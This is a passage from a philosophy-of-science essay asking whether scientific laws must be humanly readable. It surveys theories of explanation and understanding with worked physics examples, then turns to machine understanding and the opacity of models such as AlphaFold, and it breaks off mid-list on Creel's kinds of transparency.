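Researchers can use and criticise an equation that nobody can explain, so the argument from communication doesn't require a law to explain anything. But Kramer and colleagues also make understanding the goal of scientific discovery, and people usually understand why something happens through an explanation. If people must be able to follow an explanation, that is another reason to insist on readable laws. Philosophers have proposed several theories of explanation, with different implications for whether anyone must be able to read one.

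Newton's derivation of Kepler's third law makes a good test case, because almost everyone agrees that it explains something.

### From Newton's laws to Kepler's

Suppose a planet of mass m circles the sun at distance D and at a steady speed, and completes an orbit in time P.

1. The circle is 2πD long, so the planet's speed is v = 2πD/P.
2. The planet's direction keeps changing, so it is accelerating even though its speed is constant. Picture the velocity as an arrow of length v. During one orbit the arrow turns through a full circle, and its tip travels a distance of 2πv. The acceleration is therefore 2πv/P, which equals 4π²D/P².
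3. By Newton's second law, the force on the planet is its mass times its acceleration, or 4π²mD/P².
4. If nothing else pulls on the planet noticeably, this force must equal the sun's pull, GMm/D², where M is the sun's mass. Equating the two gives D³/P² = GM/4π².

Real orbits are ellipses, but Newton's laws give the same equation for them if D is the average of the planet's shortest and longest distances from the sun.

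### Explanation as deduction

Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, dates the modern study of scientific explanation from 1948. In that year, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. For example, if someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms too, and expands more than the glass did. Anyone who knew the conditions and the laws of expansion could have deduced both movements. The general form is:

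C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular conditions)

L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)

Therefore E (the event).

In the deductive-nomological model of explanation ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), E, the statement of what is being explained, must follow logically from premises that include laws, and the deduction must fail without the laws. The premises must also be testable and true.

On this theory, Kepler's law can explain why Mars takes 1.88 years to orbit the sun. The period follows from the law and a particular condition, Mars's distance from the sun. Newton's more general laws explain Kepler's law in turn. Either argument can also serve as a prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim say that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether people already know that the event has happened.

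A true general statement isn't always a law. Every apple in a certain basket may be red, but this doesn't explain why a particular apple from the basket is red. Kepler's laws also cover only a few objects, but they follow from more general laws that have no such limit, so Hempel and Oppenheim count them as derivative laws. They contrast Kepler's laws with a formula for the planets' distances from the Sun that Johann Bode put forward in the 1770s. In astronomical units, it is D = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and, after a gap, 4 for Jupiter. It works fairly well as far as Uranus, but it puts Neptune at 38.8 when the true distance is 30.1. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that Bode's formula was never a law, however probable it looked at the time. An equation-discovery program in 1780 might have returned both formulas, and nobody could have told from the formulas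 alone that only Kepler's follows from more general laws.

If an explanation must have true premises, then strictly speaking Newton's derivation explains nothing, because general relativity has shown that his theory is slightly wrong. Hempel and Oppenheim mention that relativity modifies the older laws, but they still use Newton's derivation as an example of a genuine explanation.

Hempel and Oppenheim admit to a harder problem in a footnote. Anyone can join Kepler's laws to Boyle's law for gases with the word "and", and then deduce Kepler's laws from the result. The deduction is valid and starts from a more comprehensive statement, but it only uses Kepler's laws to explain themselves. Hempel and Oppenheim could not say in general how it differs from deriving Kepler's laws from Newton's.

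### The flagpole and the barometer

A flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow 17.3 metres long when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains why the shadow is that long. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, using the same angle and the same fact about light. This second deduction also has the form Hempel's model requires of an explanation, but the shadow isn't why the pole is 10 metres high. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, such examples suggest that some explanations have a direction that Hempel's model doesn't take into account.

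Newton's equation raises the same difficulty. Astronomers use it in the form M = 4π²D³/GP² to calculate the sun's mass from the Earth's orbit. The orbit is excellent evidence of the sun's mass, but it doesn't explain why the sun has that mass.

Deductions can also include irrelevant facts. All salt that a magician has touched with a wand dissolves in water, but the wand has nothing to do with it. A reliable regularity may also connect two effects of one cause. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, gives the example of a barometer and a storm. Someone who watches the barometer can predict the storm but learns nothing about why it happens. A predictor that depends on shadows, wands and barometers can stay accurate as long as the conditions don't change, so accurate prediction is weak evidence that a model explains.

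Other critics doubted that an explanation needs to contain a law. Suppose somebody explains that a car's radiator burst because the car was left outside on a freezing night without antifreeze. According to Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, the philosopher Michael Scriven considered this kind of explanation satisfactory as it stands. He thought the law that water expands when it freezes would justify the explanation if somebody questioned it, but wasn't a missing part of it. Hempel replied that the full explanation always contains a law, and that people leave it out when it is obvious.

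### An explanation with no reader

Hempel deliberately defined explanation without referring to the person who receives it. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), he compares explanation with mathematical proof. A beginner may be convinced by an argument that a mathematician rejects, or may get lost in a sound one, but mathematicians still have a concept of proof that doesn't refer to anybody.

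He tells the story of a man whose house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television was directly under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. That one fact might satisfy the man, even if he knew nothing about how thermostats work. Hempel's theory describes the complete argument behind the answer, whether or not the man could state it.

Hempel had good reasons for separating explanation from the feeling of understanding. Some biologists had tried to explain life by a "vital force". Hempel and Oppenheim grant that the idea sounds familiar, but it came with no laws and no way to test it. The theory of relativity, by contrast, explains a great deal in terms that most people find strange.

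Hempel said that a deduction helps people understand an event by showing that it "was to be expected". Hu (2021) argues that Hempel regarded understanding as the goal of explanation and that he could do so consistently. But Hempel considered "comprehensible" a psychological term, and his test of whether an argument explains something does not use it.

If explanations are like proofs, a deduction with a billion steps explains its conclusion even though nobody could read it in a lifetime. A neural network might even supply the law for such a deduction. In principle, someone could write out the planetary network of Vafa and colleagues as one general statement that any solar system with certain past positions will have certain positions next. The network's forecasts would follow from this statement by arithmetic. Hempel could deny that the statement is a law, but he never found a definition of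 "law" that satisfied him, and his conditions don't limit a law's length. Rowan and Doostan are stricter, since they ask for a derivation that scientists can actually give.

### Fewer facts to accept

Friedman thinks that a deduction adds nothing to our understanding if it merely replaces one unexplained fact with another. Newton's laws explain Kepler's because they also imply much else, including Galileo's law of falling bodies and, if gases consist of molecules, several gas laws. Scientists can now derive all of these from the laws of mechanics instead of accepting each one separately. Friedman considers this reduction in the number of independent facts the essence of scientific explanation.

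The steps that gave Kepler's law also apply to a falling body. A body of mass m near the ground feels a force of GMm/R², where M is now the Earth's mass and R is the Earth's radius. Dividing by m gives an acceleration of GM/R², about 9.8 metres per second squared, for every falling body. The planet's mass dropped out of Kepler's law in the same way. So the fact that gravity is proportional to mass explains both why all the planets share one value of D³/P² and why a hammer and a nail fall side by side.

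An inverse-square law of gravity connects falling bodies with orbits, as the Moon shows. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is, so its acceleration should be 9.8/60², or 0.0027 metres per second squared. The formula 4π²D/P², with the Moon's distance of 384,000 kilometres and its period of 27.3 days, gives the same figure. Neither Kepler's law of orbits nor Galileo's law of falling bodies covers both cases on its own.

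To make this theory precise, Friedman needs a way to count facts, since anyone can turn four laws into one by writing "and" between them. He proposes that two statements are independent if someone could have enough evidence to accept one but not the other. An astronomer could establish Kepler's laws without learning anything about gases, so a statement that joins Kepler's laws to Boyle's law still counts as more than one fact. That statement implies Kepler's laws but doesn't explain them, because it doesn't reduce the number of facts. This solves the problem in Hempel and Oppenheim's footnote, although Kitcher later found technical faults in Friedman's definition.

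Kitcher's own theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, counts argument patterns instead. An argument pattern is a derivation with blanks and instructions for filling them in. Scientists explain more when they derive more conclusions from fewer patterns, provided the patterns tightly restrict what may go in the blanks. The derivation of Kepler's law is such a pattern. With the sun's mass in place of M, it covers the planets, and with Jupiter's mass, it covers Jupiter's moons. With the Earth's mass, it shows that a satellite must be about 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre to orbit once a day.

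Kitcher uses the same idea to deal with the flagpole. Scientists already explain the sizes of things by how they came about, for example by saying that someone cut the pole to 10 metres. Deriving sizes from shadows would add another pattern without giving any new conclusions. But Eric Barnes pointed out in 1992 that this approach fails for the planets. Astronomers can use Newton's laws to calculate where the planets are now from where they will be next year, and this pattern is just as unified as the one for forecasts. Most people would still say that the present explains the future and not the reverse.

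Unlike Hempel, Friedman thinks that a theory of explanation must also account for understanding. He accepts that understanding is psychological but denies that this makes it a matter of taste. Rational belief is psychological too, yet evidence that makes a belief rational for one person makes it rational for anyone.

His way of counting also implies that a network doesn't unify facts just because it is a single network. Suppose one network predicted the behaviour of planets, falling bodies and gases, but scientists trusted its predictions about each subject only because they had tested it on that subject. The network would then be more like several laws joined by "and".

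### Tracing causes

An obvious diagnosis of the flagpole problem is that the pole causes the shadow. Salmon developed this idea into a theory in 1984, according to which scientists explain an event by tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it. For Salmon, a causal process is one that can carry a mark. A scuffed baseball keeps its scuff as it flies, but a moving shadow distorted at one point doesn't keep the distortion as it moves on. Sunlight is a causal process, and the pole interacts with it by blocking some of it.

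Newton's gravity is a problem for Salmon's theory because it acts across empty space with no process in between. Taken literally, the theory implies that Newton didn't explain Kepler's law at all, which many philosophers are unwilling to accept. In general relativity, changes in gravity travel through space at the speed of light, so it fits Salmon's theory better.

Christopher Hitchcock found a problem that arises even when a causal process connects cause and effect. A billiard ball just struck by a cue carries both momentum and a chalk mark, but only the momentum explains what happens in the next collision. Salmon's account of causal processes doesn't distinguish the two. Similarly, Mars carries both its red colour and its mass around the sun. Newton's derivation shows which properties matter to the orbit, because the colour never enters it and the planet's mass cancels. Salmon eventually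 agreed that causal processes alone don't determine which properties are relevant.

Salmon's theory also applies to cases that no human could follow. A few grams of gas may contain 6 × 10²³ molecules, and a complete causal account of the gas's pressure would trace every molecule through all its collisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even this account would omit the fact that the molecules could have taken a huge number of other paths and produced the same pressure. A short law about pressure, volume and temperature conveys this because it doesn't mention the paths. So brevity can contribute to an explanation by leaving out details that make no difference.

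### What if the sun were heavier?

James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that to explain an outcome is to show how it would have been different if someone had intervened on the conditions. An intervention changes one thing in such a way that any effect on the outcome comes only through that thing. Sawing 2 metres off the flagpole shortens its shadow from 17.3 to 13.9 metres, but piling up earth where the shadow falls changes the shadow without changing the pole's height. Similarly, pushing a barometer's needle does not start a storm.

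Kepler's law answers some questions of this kind. If engineers moved an asteroid to a new distance from the sun, the law would give its new period. The law therefore helps explain why each planet has the period it has. But it treats D³/P² as a fixed number and doesn't show what might change it.

Newton's equation shows that if the sun's mass doubled, D³/P² would double. His theory also predicts that if the change happened overnight, the Earth would be moving too slowly to stay on its present circle. It would move into an ellipse, coming as close as a third of its present distance from the sun, and the year would last about 141 days. Nobody can double the sun's mass, but astronomers can compare planets that orbit stars of different masses.

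The network of Vafa and colleagues has no input for the sun's mass, so nobody can directly change that mass and see what the network predicts. Someone could give it a series of positions from a solar system with a heavier sun and check whether it continues the series correctly, but they would already need Newton's laws to generate the series. Other networks do take masses as inputs, and one of them might correctly predict the result of every change that anyone could test. It would then provide much of what Woodward wants from an explanation, even if nobody could interpret it.

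Woodward's theory also suits sciences with few strict laws. According to Mendel's law of segregation, each of the two versions of a gene in a parent has an even chance of ending up in a given egg or sperm cell. The law has exceptions, so some philosophers deny that it is a law. In Woodward's view it can still explain, because a generalisation needs to hold only under some changes. This helps equation discovery in subjects such as ecology, where an equation that works for one lake may fail for another.

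### Does anyone have to follow the explanation?

None of these theories makes being readable a condition of being an explanation, but they are not equally distant from it.

Friedman's account comes closest. He says that explanation simplifies "our total picture of nature". If no human could grasp the simpler picture, there might be fewer independent laws, but nobody's picture would be simpler. His formal definition doesn't require that people be able to grasp the picture, but his reason for proposing the definition seems to depend on it.

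Hempel and Kitcher require an explanation to contain explicit statements from which its conclusion follows. This favours equations, because people can write them down and reason from them, but it doesn't rule out statements and derivations that are too long for anyone to read. Kitcher prefers explanations that reuse a few patterns. These are easier to learn, but a computer could use the same patterns without anyone learning them.

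Salmon's and Woodward's theories leave the most room for explanations that no human can follow, because causes operate whether or not anyone can trace them. A shadow would depend on the height of its pole even if nobody knew geometry. However, people often use "explanation" for something one person gives another, and a fact that nobody can grasp cannot serve as an explanation in this sense.

Bas van Fraassen's theory starts from that use of the word. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argues that an explanation answers a question and that the context determines which answers are relevant. An engineer who asks why a conductor is warped may want to know what bent it or what purpose the shape serves. In one of his stories, the height of a tower explains the length of its shadow, but a character also explains the height by saying that the builder wanted a shadow of that length. Kitcher and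 Salmon reply that the builder's wish, not the shadow, explains the height. They also object that van Fraassen puts too few limits on relevance, so the positions of the stars could explain when a person died. His defenders can answer that current science excludes astrology, but then science has to supply most of the standard for a good explanation.

An answer seems to fail if the person who asked cannot follow it. Theories that tie explanation to the people who ask for it therefore support the case for readable laws more directly than other theories of explanation do, although van Fraassen's formal conditions don't require anyone to understand the answer. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) also tie understanding to context, and hold that a theory's intelligibility can change over time.

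### Are prediction and control enough?

Instrumentalists regard scientific theories as tools for predicting and controlling events. If they are right, science doesn't have to explain anything, so the need for explanation can't justify a demand for readable laws. They could say that Newton's derivation was valuable because it corrected Kepler's law and extended it to Jupiter's moons. A network that gave better forecasts would then be a further improvement.

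Van Fraassen defends a more careful position, constructive empiricism, which holds that pure science aims only for theories that are correct about everything observable. In his chapter *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, he argues that a theory's explanatory power doesn't make it more likely to be true, or even to be correct about what people can observe. He allows that looking for explanations may still be the best way to find theories that are correct in this way. He therefore denies that pure science has to explain, even though his theory ties explanation most closely to people.

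A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a standard empiricist view, which is roughly that explanations contribute to knowledge only by helping scientists get the observable facts right, and that any other value they have is practical or psychological. Someone who holds this view can accept Rowan and Doostan's observation that scientists want to know why things happen, because wanting an explanation doesn't show that science is incomplete without one.

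This reply is stronger for prediction than for control. An old table of Venus's positions is enough to forecast where the planet will be. To control something, people need to know what would happen if they changed it, and on Woodward's theory an explanation provides this knowledge. Even Hempel and Oppenheim say that explanation is important because it helps people anticipate events and, to some extent, control them. An instrumentalist who wants control therefore wants much of what Woodward calls explanation, though not necessarily in a readable form.

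Rowan and Doostan ask why a column under a heavy load can suddenly become unstable. By the standard formula, a slender column with hinged ends buckles at a load of F = π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the cross-section, and L is the column's length. An engineer can see from the formula that halving the column's length quadruples the load it can carry. An engineer using a reliable network with the same inputs could arrive at the same design, but would have to try one length after another to discover the pattern.

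## What is it for scientists to understand a theory?

In their account of scientific understanding, the philosophers de Regt and Dieks call a theory intelligible to scientists in a given context if those scientists can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation. A qualitative consequence is the direction or general shape of an effect. For example, an engineer can tell from the buckling formula that a shorter column is stronger, without calculating any loads.

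### A sealed can of air

According to the kinetic theory of gases, a gas consists of a huge number of molecules that fly about and bounce off the walls of their container. Their combined impacts produce the pressure. With this picture, we can work out whether the pressure will rise or fall without calculating anything. If somebody heats a sealed can of air, the molecules move faster. They hit the walls harder, and also more often because they cross the can in less time, so the pressure must rise. If a piston squeezes the air instead, the molecules have less distance to cover between impacts, so they hit the walls more often and the pressure rises again.

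Eastern Illinois University's *Kinetic Theory of Gases* works out the exact relation for a simplified case. A cube with sides of length L holds N molecules, each of mass m and speed v, and a third of them move along each of the three directions. A molecule hits a given wall once in every 2L/v seconds. Each impact reverses its momentum, which is a change of 2mv, so the average force is mv²/L. With N/3 molecules hitting a wall of area L², the pressure P and the volume V satisfy

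PV = Nmv²/3.

One factor of v comes from harder impacts and the other from more frequent ones. Heating the can from 20 to 100 °C makes the molecules about 13 per cent faster. The impacts are then 13 per cent harder and 13 per cent more frequent, so the pressure rises by about 27 per cent. A student could calculate this figure without knowing why the pressure rises, but one who can reason about impacts will notice the mistake at once if the calculator shows a fall.

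De Regt developed the account in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). As Höhl explains in *Scientific Understanding*, de Regt distinguishes understanding a theory, which means being able to use it, from understanding a phenomenon, which means having an adequate explanation of it. The second depends on the first, because scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself.

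This dependence arises because a theory doesn't specify how to apply it to each case. To apply the kinetic theory to a particular can, a physicist has to decide to ignore gravity, treat the molecules as points and assume that the walls don't stretch. De Regt argues that no fixed set of rules covers all such decisions, so scientists need skill and judgement, much of which they can't put into words.

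Höhl also reports his claim that scientists can't predict successfully without understanding, because they would only be guessing. This is plausible for a physicist who works from the kinetic theory, but wrong for someone who enters planetary positions into a trained network and reads off an accurate forecast.

### Intelligible to whom?

In the 2017 book, intelligibility is the value that scientists attach to the qualities of a theory that help them use it, which may include simplicity, familiar causes or a picture that people can visualise. Which qualities help depends on the scientists' skills. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin thought the test of understanding something in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of it. Physicists of his time were good at reasoning about wheels, springs and fluids, so such models suited them. Quantum theory later described atoms in ways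 that no mechanical model could reproduce, and physicists had to develop other skills.

The early history of quantum theory also shows that a theory can be more intelligible in one mathematical form than in another. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues expressed it in matrices, tables of numbers that few physicists then knew how to handle. The next year Erwin Schrödinger expressed it as a wave equation, a type of equation physicists had used for generations. The two versions make the same predictions, but many physicists found Schrödinger's much easier to use. De Regt allows for this by requiring that a theory be intelligible in at least one of its representations.

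Whether a theory is intelligible therefore depends on its users as well as on the theory. Kramer and colleagues leave open who must be able to interpret a model. De Regt's account suggests that it is a particular community with particular skills, so a model may be intelligible to physicists but not to biologists, or become intelligible later without itself changing. If a model must be interpretable to be scientific, then whether it is scientific can also vary between communities and over time. A defender of the requirement could accept that, since communities do take up old results that they once couldn't use. But then there can be no permanent list of interpretable kinds of model.

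The account also gives some support to the argument from communication. According to Höhl, de Regt ties understanding to intelligibility partly because scientists need to be able to use each other's theories and models.

### Is the criterion a test?

De Regt offers the criterion only as a sufficient condition for intelligibility, as Lawler points out in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*. A theory that fails it may still be intelligible in some other way. De Regt's name for the criterion, CIT₁, leaves room for others, though he doesn't supply any. The criterion therefore can't show on its own that a neural network is unintelligible, even if nobody can foresee, even roughly, what the network will output without running it.

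Lawler also suggests that being able to foresee a theory's consequences is a sign that the theory is intelligible, not what makes it intelligible, just as a fever is a sign of an infection. She asks how many people need access to an explanation before a community understands something, and De Regt doesn't say whether one physicist is enough. The same question arises for a law that only its discoverer can read.

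Another of Lawler's objections uses Kepler's third law. Anyone who knows the law can see without calculation that a more distant planet takes longer to orbit, so the law is intelligible by de Regt's criterion. But the law doesn't explain why distance and period are related. Lawler notes that the criterion commits de Regt to the controversial claim that citing a correlation can provide understanding.

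The philosopher Kareem Khalifa, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, worries that de Regt's conditions are too easy to meet. Someone might say that people like hilltops because their ancestors could watch for predators from them. The story is easy to follow, consistent and compatible with the fact it explains, but anybody could invent many like it, and Khalifa doubts that such stories give understanding. They are even harder to exclude because de Regt treats consistency and fit with the evidence as values that scientists may weigh differently from case to case.

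Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, objects that de Regt demands too much. A passenger may learn that air moves faster over an aeroplane's wing than under it, that faster air exerts less pressure, and that the pressure difference holds the plane up. The passenger can follow each step when someone else presents it but can't derive anything new from the theory. Newman thinks the passenger still understands why the plane stays up.

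De Regt could answer that he is describing what a community of scientists needs, and that passengers can rely on engineers who have the skills. The passenger may also understand less than it seems. Many stunt planes can fly upside down, and a passenger who can only repeat the explanation may have no idea how. An engineer would ask about the angle at which the wing meets the air.

### The feeling of understanding

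The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is often just an "aha" feeling, which known biases can produce. In a passage that Höhl quotes, he calls it "not necessarily a reliable guide to truth". Psychology experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the same year support him. People rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then lowered their ratings after trying to write down how the devices worked.

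People who value short equations risk mistaking a feeling of understanding for understanding itself, because a formula can look clear to a reader who can't use it. This is less of a problem for de Regt, who agrees that the feeling is no proof of understanding and looks at what scientists can do with a theory.

Trout's conditions for genuine understanding are that the person's belief is at least approximately true, that a reliable process produced it, and that the person has enough relevant background knowledge. Newman replies that these are conditions for knowledge. A beginner could memorise the law by which light bends when it enters water and the fact that raindrops are round, and know that a rainbow follows, but might still not see why it must.

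### Knowing the right explanation

Michael Strevens and Khalifa give correct explanations a larger role than de Regt does. For Strevens, understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it. Khalifa thinks philosophers need no special theory of understanding, because theories of explanation and knowledge are together enough.

Hubert and Malfatti (2023) set out Khalifa's view in *Towards Ideal Understanding*. A person minimally understands why something happens if they believe an approximately true explanation of it. They understand it better as they grasp more of the correct explanations and the relations between them. For example, a physicist can explain a cannonball's fall by the force of gravity or by the conversion of one form of energy into another. Someone who knows both explanations would understand the fall better after realising that the second follows from the first.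 Understanding also improves as it comes to resemble scientific knowledge, which for Khalifa involves comparing an explanation with plausible rivals.

These views differ on the beginner with the rainbow. Khalifa can credit the beginner with a little understanding, but de Regt can't until the beginner can use the theory. Strevens requires more than reciting a formula. But on all three views, someone who has only an accurate forecast doesn't yet understand why it is right.

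The argument from communication fits de Regt's view best, because it requires colleagues to gain a competence they can use and pass on. Khalifa's view has the advantage of explaining why truth matters. If an AI system gave chemists an intelligible theory that was false but fitted all their data, they could claim understanding under de Regt's conditions, but Khalifa would say they only appeared to understand.

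### Useful falsehoods

But truth can't be the whole standard, because scientists often understand things by using assumptions they know are false. The calculation for the cube of gas assumes that all the molecules have the same speed, move in only three directions and never collide, none of which is true of air. Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik both argue that such idealisations contribute to understanding despite being false. Potochnik connects this with the limits of human minds, which could not take in a complete description of the gas.

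Strevens accepts the value of idealisations but explains it differently. On his view, a false assumption shows which factors make no difference. When a model leaves out collisions between molecules, an informed reader can infer that they don't matter to the pressure of a thin gas, which is true. Understanding would then still depend on getting the relevant facts right.

de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, goes further and makes the intelligibility of a theory the crucial condition, not its truth. The disagreement is sharpest over abandoned theories. Joseph Priestley, in the eighteenth century, thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. According to Newman, Trout's conditions imply that Priestley didn't understand combustion, because no such substance exists. De Regt can say that Priestley understood some of it, as far as his theory fitted what chemists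 then knew.

If Elgin and Potochnik are right, the law that people understand best need not be the most accurate. Kepler's third law is slightly false, but a reader can understand it better than a network that is correct to the fourth decimal place. People do have to know where the approximation fails, though. An engineer who forgot that the gas calculation ignores the attraction between molecules would be surprised when a cold, dense gas turned into a liquid.

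### Huygens reads Newton

Steffen Ducheyne, a historian and philosopher of science, argues that de Regt and Dieks require too close a match between a theory and the people who understand it. His example is Christiaan Huygens, who thought that physical explanations had to refer to matter pushing on matter and therefore rejected Newton's idea that all bodies attract one another. Yet Huygens could follow both the qualitative and quantitative parts of Newton's theory, and he compared its consequences with those of his own view. The spinning Earth should be wider at the equator than from pole to pole by about 1 part in 578 if gravity only pulled bodies towards the Earth's centre, as Huygens held, but by about 1 part in 230 if every part of the Earth attracted every other part, as Newton held.

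De Regt and Dieks could reply that Huygens met their criterion because he could work out what the theory implied, so the theory was intelligible to him even though he didn't accept it as an explanation. If so, the case doesn't refute their criterion, but it does count against the idea that scientists must like a theory's qualities, or share its picture of the world, before they can understand it.

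Scientists can understand a theory without believing it, which supports the argument from communication. If only believers could understand a theory, criticism would be nearly impossible. Huygens could say exactly where he disagreed with Newton and which measurement would settle it, because Newton had written the theory in geometry that both could read. Eighteenth-century expeditions to Lapland and Peru later confirmed that the Earth is flattened at the poles.

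### Does science progress by knowing or by understanding?

If understanding takes skill as well as correct statements, a science might gain one without the other. Philosophers disagree about which of them counts as progress. Alexander Bird argues that science progresses when it accumulates knowledge. He imagines a community that happens to reach true beliefs through a hopeless method such as astrology. He thinks this isn't progress, because the beliefs have no justification.

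Finnur Dellsén proposes that science progresses when understanding increases, which happens when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world. In 1905, Albert Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, as the result of molecules hitting the particles, although physicists still disagreed about whether molecules existed. Dellsén argues that this was progress even if nobody yet had enough evidence to know that the explanation was true. Conversely, scientists could keep adding to their knowledge by recording accidental correlations, but few people would call that progress.

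Heidari and Mohseni use Dellsén's view to support their claim that science aims at understanding. They add that people can know something because they were told it, but must grasp it themselves to understand it. Bird, by contrast, could call the unexplained answers of Heidari and Mohseni's imagined oracle a great advance if scientists had good reason to trust them.

Dellsén's definition gives Heidari and Mohseni less support than they need, because its wording is "explain or predict". Researchers who learn to forecast the weather with a network can predict more aspects of the world than before, but whether they have grasped *how* to predict them depends on what "grasp" requires. If running the program is enough, opaque predictors bring progress in understanding, but they don't if people must see why the forecast comes out as it does.

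### When would a machine understand?

All these accounts concern human scientists. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, apply de Regt and Dieks's criterion to machines. They reviewed the literature and asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them reach new ideas. In one case, a simulation of ammonia (NH₃) under high pressure unexpectedly produced alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers understood this by recognising it as a process familiar from acid-base chemistry, in which one molecule passes part of itself to another. Scientists now use the idea for other materials under pressure without running a simulation.

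In 2022 Krenn and colleagues found no case in which a machine had understood something new by itself. They proposed two sufficient conditions for understanding. The first is that a machine can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context. The second is that it can transfer its understanding to a human expert. A program that found the best battery material wouldn't necessarily meet the first condition, because it might be unable to apply the underlying principles elsewhere.

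They turn the second condition into a test. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the teacher understands the theory.

A machine that passed by teaching people something true would give a human community much of what it wants, since at least one person could then use the theory and teach it to others. Krenn and colleagues believe, with little argument, that such a transfer should always be possible, even for ideas far beyond what experts know today. If Potochnik is right that scientists fit their theories to limited human minds, a machine without those limits might use theories that no person could learn, and so meet the first condition but never the second.

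De Regt co-wrote a second proposal, *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024), which identifies three faults in the test. A good teacher may fail because the student is slow. A teacher and student who are equally wrong may pass, because their explanations are equally bad. And different referees may reach different verdicts, because nobody has specified which contexts to ask about. Barman and colleagues would instead test the student before and after the lessons, with different questions on the same material, and test the teacher separately.

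Their own measure of understanding has three levels, each with its own kind of question. For the can of air, the questions might be:

- What is the pressure in the can?
- Why does it rise when someone heats the can?
- What would happen if the can held twice as much air, or if it had a leak?

The last level is the hardest because it requires knowing how to use an explanation and where it stops applying. Doubling the air changes a quantity already in the theory, whereas the leak introduces something from outside it. Barman and colleagues want each scientific community to write such questions for its own subject and combine them into a shared benchmark. They offer a framework but report no scores.

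Barman and colleagues argue that only performance should count. They see no reason to require consciousness or a human-like brain from a machine, since teachers judge students by their answers without looking inside their heads. But a machine can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) reports that BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. It did this by using accidental clues in the wording, such as the word "not", and did no better than chance once researchers removed them. People rarely use such clues, so a test that works for people may not work for a machine. Barman and colleagues recommend varied questions whose answers aren't on the internet, which reduces this risk but can't exclude clues that nobody has noticed.

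Barman and colleagues suggest giving machines questions that nobody can answer yet and checking the answers once experiments can test them. A machine that got them right might well have new understanding, but its high score wouldn't be enough for a human community, because researchers could be left with only a list of correct answers. The proposal also tests a student before and after the lessons, which shows whether people have gained anything.

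Freeborn (2026) sets the least demanding standard in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, which doesn't require a system to explain anything to anyone. On his account, a system understands a property of a target if four conditions hold: the system contains an adequate model of part of the target; the model tracks the property without merely memorising examples; stable links connect the model's terms to the target; and the system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

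Freeborn trained a small network, with 4,481 parameters, on 262,144 points in and around a doughnut-shaped surface. For each point, the network learned a number that is zero on the surface. The training data contained no labels for holes, but the surface the network learned had exactly one hole, and Freeborn concludes that the system understands this feature of the shape. But the network doesn't report the hole; a separate, fixed program extracts the surface and counts the holes. Freeborn treats this program as part of the system that understands.

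He suspects that networks usually achieve what he calls fractured understanding. They pick up real regularities, but in pieces that work locally and in terms that don't match the natural quantities of the subject. The planetary network of Vafa and colleagues fits this description because it yielded a different force law for each sample of solar systems.

By Freeborn's standard, a network could understand the planets even if astronomers learned nothing from it except where the planets will be. He accepts that this falls short of an ideal of scientific understanding, which values symbols partly because other investigators can inspect, criticise and improve what someone has written in them. He compares a network's grasp with that of a physicist catching a ball, who has a good model of its flight but can't write it down, although the physicist can at least show someone else how to catch.

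Heidari and Mohseni say the members of a human community need three abilities: to explain a result, to challenge and if necessary reject it, and to continue the work without depending on one particular AI system. Lessons from a machine might provide the first ability quickly. Barman and colleagues' proposed tests could measure it, and questions about what would happen in other conditions would measure some of the second. To check the third, someone would have to repeat the test much later, with the machine switched off.

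## Can a model that nobody can read still be scientific knowledge?

Biologists who need to know a protein's shape often look it up in AlphaFold's database, though nobody can say exactly how the program got from the protein's chemical sequence to that shape. The shapes might be scientific knowledge even if the program that predicts them isn't. So AlphaFold may not refute the claim that a model must be interpretable to be scientific, even though it is the obvious candidate for a counterexample.

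### What exactly is opaque?

Humphreys, whose definition of opacity many philosophers use, distinguished a mild form from a severe one. As Koskinen (2023) explains in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, a process is opaque in the mild sense to anyone who doesn't know everything relevant about it. A biologist who doesn't know how a microscope works can ask the engineer who built it. Humphreys's definition describes the severe form, essential opacity, which nobody can remove by asking because it comes from the limits of human minds. He thought in 2009 that computer simulations were already essentially opaque, since no person or group could follow their steps.

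The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), separates three things that people may know about a program:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general procedure that turns inputs into outputs.
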